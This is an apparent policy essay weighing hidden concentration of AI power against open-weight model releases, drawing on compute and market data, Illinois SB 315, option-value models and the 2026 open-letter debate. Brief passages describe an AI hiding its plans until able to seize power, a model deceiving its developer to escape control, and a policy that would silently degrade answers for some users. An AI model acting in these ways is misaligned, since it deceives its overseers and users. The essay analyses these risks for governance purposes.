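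Public acts also differ in whether anyone can stop them. Moonshot gave 11 days' notice before publishing Kimi K3's weights, and no outside body had to approve the release. Nvidia announced its purchase of Hugging Face almost four months before the earliest planned completion date, and regulators could ask a court to block the deal. For public acts, the rules on concentration may give more useful warning than the rules on proliferation, because merger law requires companies to wait.

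Secrecy causes different problems for the two errors. If a government learns that someone stole a dangerous model two years ago, it probably can't recover the copies, but it can still look for the people using them and strengthen its defences. If it learns that a company has spent two years secretly gaining control over the systems the government depends on, the company may be able to stop it from responding. Gradual proliferation can also weaken a government, by making limits on training impossible to enforce. But it usually leaves officials free to try something else, while concentration may put their information, budget and security forces under the control of the people they need to restrain.

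## What could make gradual entrenchment visible early enough to act?

People can respond to a gradual shift of control only if they learn about it from someone who is still independent of those gaining control. Researchers, investors and a payments company already publish figures on who controls AI, but nobody is required to act when those figures change.

### Who owns computing power, and who uses it

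Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI doesn't sell chips, but it depends on other people's data. It works out who owns Nvidia's chips by combining Nvidia's disclosures with analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending.

Measures of who owns chips can also miss changes in who uses them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that belongs to xAI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The deal gave Anthropic computing power equal to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips but did not change who owned the data centre.

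The same article estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half. If OpenAI and Anthropic start at 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and chip production may not keep up.

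A monitor could easily miss the first year of such a rise, because estimates of a company's share of running compute depend on how long chips take to go into operation after they are sold. If the delay is three months, the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. If it is six months, the total was about 12 million. OpenAI's 1.7 million would be 11% of the larger total or 14% of the smaller. The higher share is about a third more than the lower one, and the leaders' share in the illustration also rises by a third each year.

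### Who sells the models

Estimates of AI companies' sales to businesses disagree even about which company sells the most. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, surveyed about 500 American executives for the investment firm Menlo Ventures and combined the answers with a model of the market. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 large companies for another investor, Andreessen Horowitz. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, gives October figures from Ramp, a provider of corporate cards and bill payment that counts how many of its customers pay each AI company.

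| Source | What it counts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues, December 2025 | Business spending on models through APIs | 40% | 27% | Menlo has invested in Anthropic |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Large companies' spending on models | Not stated | About 56% | Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Ramp customers that pay each company | 44.8% | 40.6% | Ramp sells payment services |

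Each investor's survey puts one of that investor's own portfolio companies in first place. Wang and colleagues disclose their firm's stake, and TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) describes Menlo's stake as substantial. Bias may not explain the whole difference between the surveys, because Wang and colleagues left out start-ups that make AI coding tools, and Anthropic is strongest in coding.

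Tully and colleagues also reported the 88% combined share for three providers that the World Economic Forum article used to argue for open-weight models. The third provider is Google, with 21%. The 88% covers only API use, not subscriptions to chat applications.

Ramp's figures have different gaps. Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) notes that they miss free use and that Ramp's customers tend to adopt technology early. Kharazian reported that 16% of businesses were paying both OpenAI and Anthropic in February, so the two companies' percentages can't be added together. The figures also count a firm with one subscription the same as a firm that spends millions, although 1% of businesses in Ramp's data provide 80% of the two companies' business revenue there.

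A company can have a high market share without being entrenched. By Tully and colleagues' estimates, the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 69% in 2023 to 88% in 2025, but the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities often use to measure concentration, may have risen only slightly or even fallen. The index adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The three companies contributed 2,693 points in 2023 and 2,770 in 2025. All the others together contributed at most 961 points in 2023 and at most 144 in 2025, so their contribution may have fallen by more than the three companies' contribution rose.

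The index barely moved because OpenAI's share dropped from 50% to 27% while its rivals grew. This is evidence against entrenchment, but the market is growing so fast that much of the change may come from new spending rather than from customers switching. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of large companies were testing or using at least three model families, but that switching was becoming more expensive. To detect entrenchment, a monitor would have to track existing customers and see whether they can still leave.

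Anyone can calculate the index for banking markets with CASSIDI, a public tool linked from the website that carries FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). A similar tool for AI markets would need reliable sales figures from AI companies.

### What outsiders mostly can't measure

No one seems to publish regular measurements of the gap between the models companies use internally and those they sell. Customers' spending is only an indirect sign of how much work people have handed over to AI. If AI agents worked evenly around the clock, weekends would account for two-sevenths (29%) of their use. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that AI use by Ramp's business customers falls sharply at weekends, as their card spending does, and that weekend use isn't rising. People therefore still seem to direct most of this work. But an AI company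 doesn't buy its own models through Ramp, so these data can't show how much of its research it has automated.

Most figures on AI's share of AI research come from the companies, and some cover only code, which is just part of research. For example, Stix and colleagues cite that Google used AI to write more than a quarter of its new code as early as 2024.

Even an accurate measure of AI's share of research work would be hard to interpret. Suppose AI does its part instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes twice as fast when AI does 50% of the work, ten times as fast at 90% and 20 times as fast at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% adds more speed than going from 0% to 90%. Real research would speed up less, because experiments take time, but anyone monitoring the percentage who waited for a large change could still wait too long.

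For governments, the most useful measure would be how long an office could keep working if its AI supplier stopped serving it. Spending doesn't measure this. Tully and colleagues estimate that sales of AI applications built for government came to $350 million in 2025, but an office that spends little may depend heavily on one system. An office could test its dependence by switching the system off for a day each year. The suspension of Fable 5 was a poor test because it came only three days after customers got the model. A planned test could also mislead if staff prepared for the day and postponed difficult work.

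### Tripwires

A tripwire would require a decision once such measurements crossed a preset threshold. The body that has to respond may still decide badly, but it can't use the small size of the latest change as a reason to delay.

AI laws already contain thresholds, but these measure the computing used to train a model. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains that Illinois, New York and California regulate developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A handful of models exceeded this threshold in mid-2026, but analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

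A developer can avoid a computing threshold by stopping just short of it, and better algorithms will let developers build equally capable models with less computing. A market-share threshold would invite similar evasion. If a review began at 40%, a provider could route some sales through a partner and report 39%. Companies did something similar when small mergers no longer had to be reported. A regulator can make evasion harder by combining measures that a company can't easily keep low at the same time, and by keeping the power to investigate below the threshold. Illinois, for example, counts affiliates' revenue as part of a developer's, so a developer can't lower its total by splitting itself in two.

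Setting the level low enough to leave time for action causes false alarms, as in the newspaper example, and people may learn to ignore them. One answer is to keep the response small when the evidence is weak. A 46% chance of a false alarm is too high to justify breaking up a company, but it might be acceptable for asking a ministry to publish a plan for replacing its supplier. Only the stricter alarm would lead to drastic action. Even this has limits, because officials who have written several unnecessary plans may reuse an old one when a new one is needed.

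### Keeping the baseline fixed

A tripwire that measures change needs a fixed baseline, and Ramp's index shows how easily a baseline can shift by accident. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reported that in April 2026, 34.4% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) then announced an improved counting method, which put Anthropic at 41.0%, up 2.5 points in a month, and OpenAI at 39.5%, down 0.1 points.

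These changes imply that OpenAI was still ahead in April under the new method, by 39.6% to 38.5%. Comparing April's old figure with May's new one would make OpenAI appear to jump seven points in a month when it hardly moved.

Archives can prevent this mistake. ALFRED, another tool on the FRED website, keeps economic data as they stood on past dates. An AI monitor could do the same and publish its old and new methods side by side whenever it changed them. It would still need to start before much dependence built up.

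### Powers that end unless someone renews them

Governments can also put expiry dates on powers. A power usually continues until its opponents organise to repeal it, but one with an expiry date lapses unless its supporters organise to renew it and defend it in public.

Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed in 2020 after several extensions. An expiry date guarantees a decision, but legislators may renew a power out of habit. If each renewal has a 95% chance of passing, a power that comes up for renewal every four years has a 77% chance of surviving for more than 20 years.

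Contracts for AI systems already expire, so a legislature could attach a condition to their renewal. A ministry might have to show that it had recently worked without the system or moved some of its work to another supplier. The condition would have to apply from the first contract. After ten years, a ministry that failed the test would depend on the system too much to let the contract end, so the legislature would probably grant it an exception.

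### Reviewing acquisitions as a series

A company can also grow through purchases that each look too small to matter. Suppose a company with 20% of a market buys four rivals in turn, each with 2%. A merger raises the Herfindahl–Hirschman index by twice the product of the two companies' shares, so the purchases add 80, 88, 96 and 104 points. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, an increase of more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market is a reason to presume harm. Only the fourth purchase exceeds that threshold by itself, although the first three together add 264 points.

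The guidelines therefore allow agencies to examine a series of acquisitions as a whole, and the Justice Department has looked at several of Nvidia's deals together. But companies can combine resources without an acquisition. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its engineers, and Anthropic rented Colossus 1. Agencies would catch more of these steps if companies had to report every large transfer of technology, staff or computing power, whatever its legal form.

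### Information from inside companies

None of these devices can detect a company's private use of its best models unless an insider provides information. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers describe a highly advanced system's abilities, test results and safety measures to selected staff and government agencies before using it internally. They also propose an internal board to supervise such use. They suggest that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return. This might persuade companies to cooperate, but a government that had made such a deal might be reluctant to punish a company for what it disclosed.

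Illinois will require some disclosure of this kind. EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* reports that large developers must regularly send a state agency summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. But a company could file an accurate summary and leave out how it was using its models to overtake competitors or influence officials, because those uses might not pose a catastrophic risk.

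Employees can reveal what a company's reports omit. The Illinois law bans retaliation against whistleblowers and requires large developers to set up anonymous internal channels, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. An internal channel may fail when a report goes to the people it accuses, so employees also need a safe way to reach someone outside the company.

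Automation could weaken this protection even if the law stays the same, because fewer employees would know about a secret plan. Suppose each employee who knows has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 99%. If AI has replaced most of them and only ten know, the chance is 40%, and if three know, it is 14%. 80,000 Hours expects such replacement to leave a few people in AI companies with much more power.

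A government could place its own evaluators inside the largest AI companies, where they could question staff and inspect systems directly. US bank regulators station examiners at the biggest banks for the same reason, but this doesn't always work. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades run from London, despite having dozens of examiners on site. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had withheld information, but also that the regulator had failed to follow up reports of broken risk limits. To prevent the same failure, evaluators in AI companies would need a duty to report outside their own agency, and whoever receives the reports would need a duty to respond.

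### What the rules of 2026 require

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes furthest among US state laws. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. From 2028, these developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and pay independent auditors to check every year whether they comply. They must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger.

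OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the technology group TechNet objected to making private auditors make highly subjective judgements without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, was satisfied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. After the governor signed the bill, Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objected that the profession the law relies on doesn't exist. Auditors have until 2028 to prepare, but the lack of standards matters more than the lack of firms, because each developer writes its own plan and might pass an audit by faithfully following a weak one.

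The law barely addresses concentration of power. Developers must file annual statements of who owns them and report incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to escape control if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. None of the main duties cover whether a developer has become too important to its customers or to the state. The duties also fall mostly on developers and auditors. The attorney general can seek penalties but apparently doesn't have to respond to a bad audit, and private citizens can't sue. The maximum penalty for a repeated violation is $3 million, which is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the strictest category.

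New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 also require safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but not annual independent audits. They too focus on dangers from models. In their 2025 versions, two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and required AI auditors to register, respectively. AB 1405 would also have given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Better auditors would improve any audit, but neither version would have required them to look for concentrated power.

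The EU's AI Act comes slightly closer. The European Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk partly because of its reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. This is a rare example of an AI rule that considers how many businesses depend on a model. The classification requires the developer to test the model and reduce its risks, but does not require it to make leaving easier for those businesses. The Commission can enforce these duties, whereas a company could ignore a finding under the White House accord without breaking the law, because the accord is voluntary.

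A legislature that wanted to monitor concentration could add questions to the Illinois audit. An auditor already inside a company could ask how long the company had used its best model before selling it, which public bodies relied on it, and whether those bodies could stop relying on it. The legislature would also have to decide which agency must respond to the answers, and by when.

### When a safeguard protects the people it should check

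Formal checks can make matters worse if they stop working but people still trust them. Suppose half of all AI companies have a serious problem, and audits pass 95% of the sound companies and 80% of those with a serious problem. A company that passes still has a 46% chance of having a serious problem, down from 50%, but it can now answer critics by pointing to its audit.

Complaint procedures carry a similar danger. A ministry that lets citizens appeal decisions made with AI seems accountable even if the appeals go to officials who can't understand or overrule the system. Citizens spend their effort on appeals instead of protest, and each rejection creates a record that the ministry followed the rules. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that such procedures are least useful when people most need them, because using them takes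 expertise and standing that people have lost by then.

Sahoo's simulation suggests that ways to contest decisions, combined with rules that direct attention to high-impact problems, would delay an irreversible loss of human capacity but not prevent it. The loss would come after 25 to 35 years instead of 15 to 20. These dates come from the model's assumptions rather than observations of real institutions, so they are weak evidence that the loss is inevitable. Even if they were right, the delay would be a reason to adopt the procedures, since people could use the extra years to build something better.

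Officials can also check whether a complaint procedure still works by submitting test complaints about decisions they know to be wrong and publishing how many succeed. A low success rate for ordinary complaints could mean that most were unjustified, but that could not explain a low rate for the test complaints. Giving an appeal body the power to suspend a decision while it investigates would make it harder to keep the procedure only for show.

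80,000 Hours warns that power-seeking officials could remove safeguards that become inconvenient. No rule can fully prevent this, but abolishing a safeguard by law is a public act on a known date. If citizens and courts have agreed beforehand to treat abolition as a warning, it can give them the shared signal that a gradual process otherwise lacks. Underfunding a safeguard or leaving its posts empty gives a weaker signal.

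Sahoo would require a supermajority to change the budgets of institutions that work on prevention, which would make it harder to cut their funding unnoticed. But Fidesz used two-thirds requirements to protect its own arrangements in Hungary, and a company's allies could do the same for rules that favoured it. It is safer to protect the collection and publication of data this way than to protect any particular policy. A later majority could then change how it regulates AI companies, but would find it harder to stop the public from seeing the result.

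## Does the difference in visibility favour restricting releases or allowing them?

Governments would need years to build that kind of monitoring, and developers are publishing weights in the meantime. A release usually has a date, but people may gradually lose their power to correct mistakes, with no single day on which it happens. This difference can support restricting releases or allowing them.

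### The case for restricting releases

A government that blocks a release can still permit it later, but it can't take back the weights of a dangerous model once they are published. Effort is also best concentrated before publication, while one developer holds the files and makes one decision. A good test at that stage can prevent the harm that thousands of people might later do with copies.

Entrenchment leaves more chances to correct a mistake than a release does. A company that wants control over a government's decisions needs a long series of contracts, appointments and acquisitions, and customers, courts, regulators or voters might stop it at any step. Hungarians removed Fidesz after 16 years, long after the first European warnings had failed. People can miss most of the steps as long as they catch one in time. Precaution should therefore be reserved for decisions that can't be reversed,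 such as releasing a model, and ordinary politics can deal with the rest.

### The case for allowing them

If criminals use a published model to break into hospitals, the hospitals notice, patients complain and newspapers report it. The weights stay public, but the damage is visible and society can still respond. Governments can pay for repairs, prosecute the attackers and block the next release.

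Entrenchment weakens that ability. Officials who get their advice from one company's models may never learn what they can no longer check. Restricting releases could itself be a step towards entrenchment, because it leaves people more dependent on a few hosted models, and each restriction will come with a respectable safety reason. Open weights reduce this dependence. A ministry can keep running a downloaded model when its supplier raises prices, and a researcher independent of the supplier can use one to check its forecasts. People should therefore accept the visible harms of open releases to preserve their power to correct harms they can't see.

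### Ten steps and one blind spot

The two cases differ in whether many steps provide many chances to intervene. Suppose a company needs ten steps to entrench itself and has a 10% chance of being stopped at each one. If those chances are independent, the company has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of completing all ten steps. Society therefore has about a 65% chance of stopping it, which is good protection given how weak each check is.

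Now suppose every regulator relies on the same company's reports. In 10% of cases the reports are honest and the regulators stop the process at the first step. In the other 90% the regulators see nothing wrong at any step. Each step on its own still has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, but the ten steps together offer no more protection than one.

The chance of stopping the process may also fall as it goes on, because each step leaves people less able to reverse it. If the chance starts at 10% and drops by one percentage point each time, the total chance of stopping the process is 43%. If it halves each time, the total is 19%, even after a thousand steps. If the chances were independent and stayed at 10%, thirty steps would bring the total to 96%. A long process therefore protects people only if the later chances are reasonably good and don't depend on the same source of information.

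AI may give its users shared blind spots. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that three companies supply most of the models businesses use through APIs, so a failure in their services could cause correlated failures across many customers. That argument is about breakdowns, but customers who share a supplier could also share its biases and omissions.

Several chances to respond can fail for the same reason even when everything is public. Hungary's laws were public, but EU governments had to act unanimously, so one government friendly to Hungary's could block the response to all of them. In Poland, a court with its own powers forced the government to retreat over Supreme Court judges even though other bodies had failed. Separate institutions can provide separate chances to respond, as long as they can act without one another's consent.

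### What it is worth to wait

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) found that, in important cases, uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs favours some restriction of it. The reason is quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

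Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain the idea with a two-period model of land development, which also fits publishing an AI model's weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing now brings a benefit of 2 this year. There is an 80% chance that the AI model will prove safe and bring another 10 later, and a 20% chance that it will prove dangerous and cause harm of 20. Tests over the coming year will show which.

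- Publishing now is worth 2 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6.
- Waiting a year and then publishing regardless is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Waiting a year and then publishing only if the model is safe is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

A developer that ignores what it will learn from the tests values publishing now at 6 and waiting at 4, so it publishes. If it takes the tests into account, it values waiting at 8, so it waits. The option value is 4, the difference between the two values of waiting, and it equals the expected loss the developer avoids by not publishing a dangerous model.

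This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't rule out irreversible acts. If publishing brought a benefit of 5 this year instead of 2, publishing now would be worth 9, and the developer should go ahead. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's similar point that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, but that one still has to weigh those benefits against the costs.

The answer also depends on whether people can learn only by acting. An oil company may have to drill a well to find out whether there is any oil, which strengthens the case for some drilling. Fisher and Hanemann thought research could usually reveal environmental costs without any development. Open-weight models fall between these cases. Developers can learn a great deal by hosting a model first and fine-tuning it as an attacker would, but they can't learn what thousands of strangers will invent with the files until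 after release.

### When waiting is also irreversible

The calculation so far assumes that waiting loses only a year's benefit. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, shows why this assumption matters. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which favours cutting emissions early. But a power station that buys equipment to cut emissions can't get its money back if the danger turns out to be small, which favours waiting. Pindyck reports Charles Kolstad's result that faster learning is a reason to emit less at the start if a policy has no unrecoverable costs. If some costs are unrecoverable, uncertainty can be a reason to emit either more or less at the start.

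Restricting releases can also do irreversible harm. Customers may rebuild their software around hosted models, developers of open models may shut down, and an agency with the power to block releases may gain allies who defend it. The theory implies that the irreversible act should be delayed, so it gives no clear answer when both acts are irreversible. Barnett argues for acting early because governments may recognise a threshold only after crossing it, and this reasoning applies to mistakenly restricting releases as well as to mistakenly allowing them.

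The option value calculation can include the ten-step example. Suppose that withholding the model for a year has a 10% chance of starting a ten-step process of entrenchment, which causes a loss of 30 if nobody stops it, and that publishing the model would eliminate this risk. Publishing is still worth 6, and waiting is worth 8 minus the expected loss from entrenchment.

| Chance of stopping each step | Chance of stopping the process | Value of waiting | Better choice |
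|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10%, independent | 65% | 7.0 | Wait |
| Falls by one point per step | 43% | 6.3 | Wait |
| Halves with each step | 19% | 5.6 | Publish |
| 10%, but one cause hides every step | 10% | 5.3 | Publish |

Whether a model with given dangers should be withheld or published depends on whether society's later chances to correct entrenchment are real, which nobody has measured. The other numbers matter at least as much. Going from independent chances to a single shared one raises the risk of completed entrenchment about 2.6-fold, but estimates of how bad either catastrophe would be could easily differ by more than that.

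The table also favours openness by assuming that publishing one model removes the whole risk of entrenchment, which is unlikely. In the last row, where one cause hides every step, publishing is better only if it removes at least three-quarters of that risk. Published weights let people keep using a model, but they don't supply the computing power to train its successor, and Grey and Segerie attribute the present dominance of five companies to the need for that computing power. The case for openness therefore depends both on entrenchment being hard to see and on releases doing much to prevent it.

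### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reports that several leading figures in AI spoke against the ban, and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia used his first post on X to share a letter opposing restrictions. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, notes that OpenAI signed it late and Anthropic did not sign.

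The signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that closed models are also dangerous because they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that dependence on a few providers creates single points of failure. Their argument about visibility concerns how models behave. They also warn that control of critical technology could become concentrated, but they don't claim that the public would fail to notice. Many of them sell chips, cloud services or software that open models make more useful.

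Amodei replied for Anthropic three days later. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the letter that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and give customers more control. But he stressed that nobody can withdraw released weights, and he rejected the assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take years. If he is right, society could see the harm and still be unable to respond in time, so the visibility of the harm would be much less of an advantage.

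Amodei still wants mandatory tests to decide which models governments restrict, open or closed, rather than restrictions on releases as a class. His main worry is a different kind of concentration, in which an authoritarian government builds the most powerful AI and uses it for permanent military superiority or for repression. He suggests that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army and security services. He uses this point about visibility to argue for limits on chip sales, because a ban on open weights wouldn't affect a model that nobody publishes.

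### Who could leave, and who is watching?

Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter, doubts that control over hosted models is worth much. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), he points out that a provider's power to revoke access comes from its contract with customers and so binds nobody else. He writes that the people Amodei fears were never customers. That goes too far, because an attacker can open an account like anyone else. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a guest essay against restrictions, accepts that access limits and filters at OpenAI and Anthropic measurably reduce several risks.

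Krikorian thinks the contest for control is moving to the software around a model, which decides what the model can remember, see and do. He compares AI customers to farmers who own their tractors while the manufacturer controls the software. In his account, the large AI companies are quietly locking up this layer, and the developers who could keep it open mostly don't realise that the decision is theirs. This comes close to the claim that people overlook entrenchment, but he offers it as a call to action and doesn't compare it with the visibility of harm from releases. He also advises developers to keep a second, open model ready so that they can easily leave their main supplier, which would directly preserve the capacity to reverse.

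Andy Konwinski describes the gradual process more explicitly in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He writes that AI is drifting towards concentration through compounding decisions that are mostly rational and well-intentioned. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently make its product's answers worse for users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski takes this as evidence that a company had assumed a right to govern the field. The episode is equally evidence for the other side, since critics noticed a questionable step and got it undone.

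Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation worries that the authorities can see too much. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in Journal of Democracy, he imagines a dissident planning a protest with an AI model late at night. If she uses a hosted model, her government might demand the records from the company or steal them, whereas if she runs a model on her own computer, only she has the records. Gladstein acknowledges that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants that activists need.

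On his argument, open weights can help people resist entrenchment even when everyone can see it happening, because people need private ways to organise. But developers can't monitor how a downloaded model is used, and this protects criminals as well as dissidents. A policy that makes downloaded models easier to monitor would reduce secrecy for both groups.

The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* also argues that the risk to innovation and liberty from government restrictions is greater than any security risk from open models.

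### Waiting for the first foreshock

Scott Alexander bases his position most directly on visibility. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that the public hates to prepare for disasters but reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, after they begin. Campaigners should therefore use their limited influence to push for early action only where waiting for the "first foreshock" would mean acting too late. A superintelligent AI that planned to seize power would hide until it was ready, so this danger requires early action. Criminals who use open-weight models for hacking will do visible damage, and governments will respond long before the internet collapses.

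Alexander is neutral on open weights and doubts they can last. He values them because they might let people enter an age of advanced AI as free "yeomen" instead of "corporate serfs", but he doesn't argue that people would fail to notice they had become serfs. He makes an exception only for AI takeover, though his test could be extended to a company that gains power in secret, since waiting for a visible sign might be too late there as well.

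He also expects closed models to give about six months' warning of what open ones will do. That fits the UK estimate of four to seven months for cyber capabilities. Hedlin (2026) cites this estimate in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, which urges the United States to develop safer open-weight models of its own.

Bioterrorism is a harder case for Alexander's argument. He expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should alarm governments in time. He admits that attacks are rare enough that none might happen in between. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If attacks occur at random, on average once every two years, and effectiveness doubles every four months, the interval lasts three years and has a 22% chance of passing without an attack. If effectiveness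 doubles every month, the interval lasts nine months and the chance is 69%. But Alexander argues that AI would probably make attacks more frequent too, and that hacking alone would get people's attention.

Even a prompt ban can't recall models that developers have already published. Suppose a government takes a year after the first attack to ban dangerous releases, and models' effectiveness for attackers doubles every four months. By then developers may have published models eight times as effective as the one that caused the alarm. Alexander's approach works only if the harm from those models is tolerable. It may be for hacking, because people can repair software. The approach is much riskier for biology, where Amodei expects a delay in building defences.

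The essay in AI Frontiers recommends allowing powerful open models by default and restricting them only when there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure could reduce. This standard would stop governments from restricting releases on speculation alone, but a government that also applied it to the concentration of power would seldom act on that either, because hidden power leaves little strong evidence. The essay's own warning about "digital feudalism" would not meet the standard, because it is a forecast.

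### Policies that try to prevent both errors

*AI Frontiers* and Amodei disagree about precaution, but both accept outside testing before release, at least for the most capable models. A government could require such tests and limit the tester's powers by law. It could publish the criteria in advance, confine the tester to a few severe dangers, let developers appeal to a court, and end the tester's powers after a few years unless legislators renewed them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes similar expiry dates for the authority people give to AI systems, and independent oversight bodies that can demand evidence.

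Much would depend on what happens when the tester misses its deadline or can't reach a conclusion. If the developer may then release the model, a dangerous one could be released because it was hard to test. If the developer must wait, the tester can block a release by doing nothing, and large companies may lobby it to be slow with their rivals. A tester that examines only planned releases would also overlook a company that never releases its best model, so tripwires for concentration would have to cover that case.

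Another compromise is to give a model to selected defenders first and to the public later. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares this with immediate public release in a game between a defender and an attacker, and finds that early access for defenders is better across the range of costs it examines. Its inputs are a panel's estimates, not measurements of real attacks.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, explains when such a head start is useful. Withholding a model delays only those who can't get an equivalent elsewhere. In his baseline, sophisticated attackers get a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43, so restriction can delay defenders longer than attackers. But casual attackers have few substitutes, and publication would help them most. Each of the four policies he compares, from controlled access to release with few restrictions,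 comes out best under some assumptions. His baseline partly builds in the case for restriction, because it assumes irreversible harm from open release and none from controlled access. He notes that political capture could make controlled access irreversibly harmful too, and he varies this assumption in further tests.

Defenders selected for early access benefit only if they finish their repairs before the public release and before attackers find a substitute for the model. If defenders need six months on average and attackers need Commey's 1.05 years, with both times random, a six-month head start succeeds 52% of the time. A full year raises this to 64%, and an unlimited head start to only 68%. A longer head start also gives the chosen companies better AI than everyone else for longer. Since a long head start adds little protection against attacks but considerably increases concentration,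 it should have an end date that those companies can't extend.

| Policy | How a dangerous model could still spread | How control could still concentrate |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests by a tester with limited powers | People discover the danger later, or a foreign developer ignores the rules | The best models stay inside companies, where the tester doesn't look |
| Defenders first, the public later | Repairs take longer than the head start | Selected companies keep their advantage if the date slips |
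| Open release only behind the frontier | Older models become dangerous as users improve them | A few companies always have the best models |
| A publicly funded research commons | More people and sites have access to weights that someone could steal | The government that pays for it gains influence |

AI Frontiers describes an emerging, informal consensus among American companies to release models that are behind the frontier. Konwinski proposes a commons that would give outside researchers powerful models and large amounts of computing so that they could work at the frontier too. They could then check the leading companies' claims without every user getting a permanent copy of the weights. He concedes that the commons could not match those companies' budgets, so its researchers might still be examining last year's models while a company used a much better one internally.
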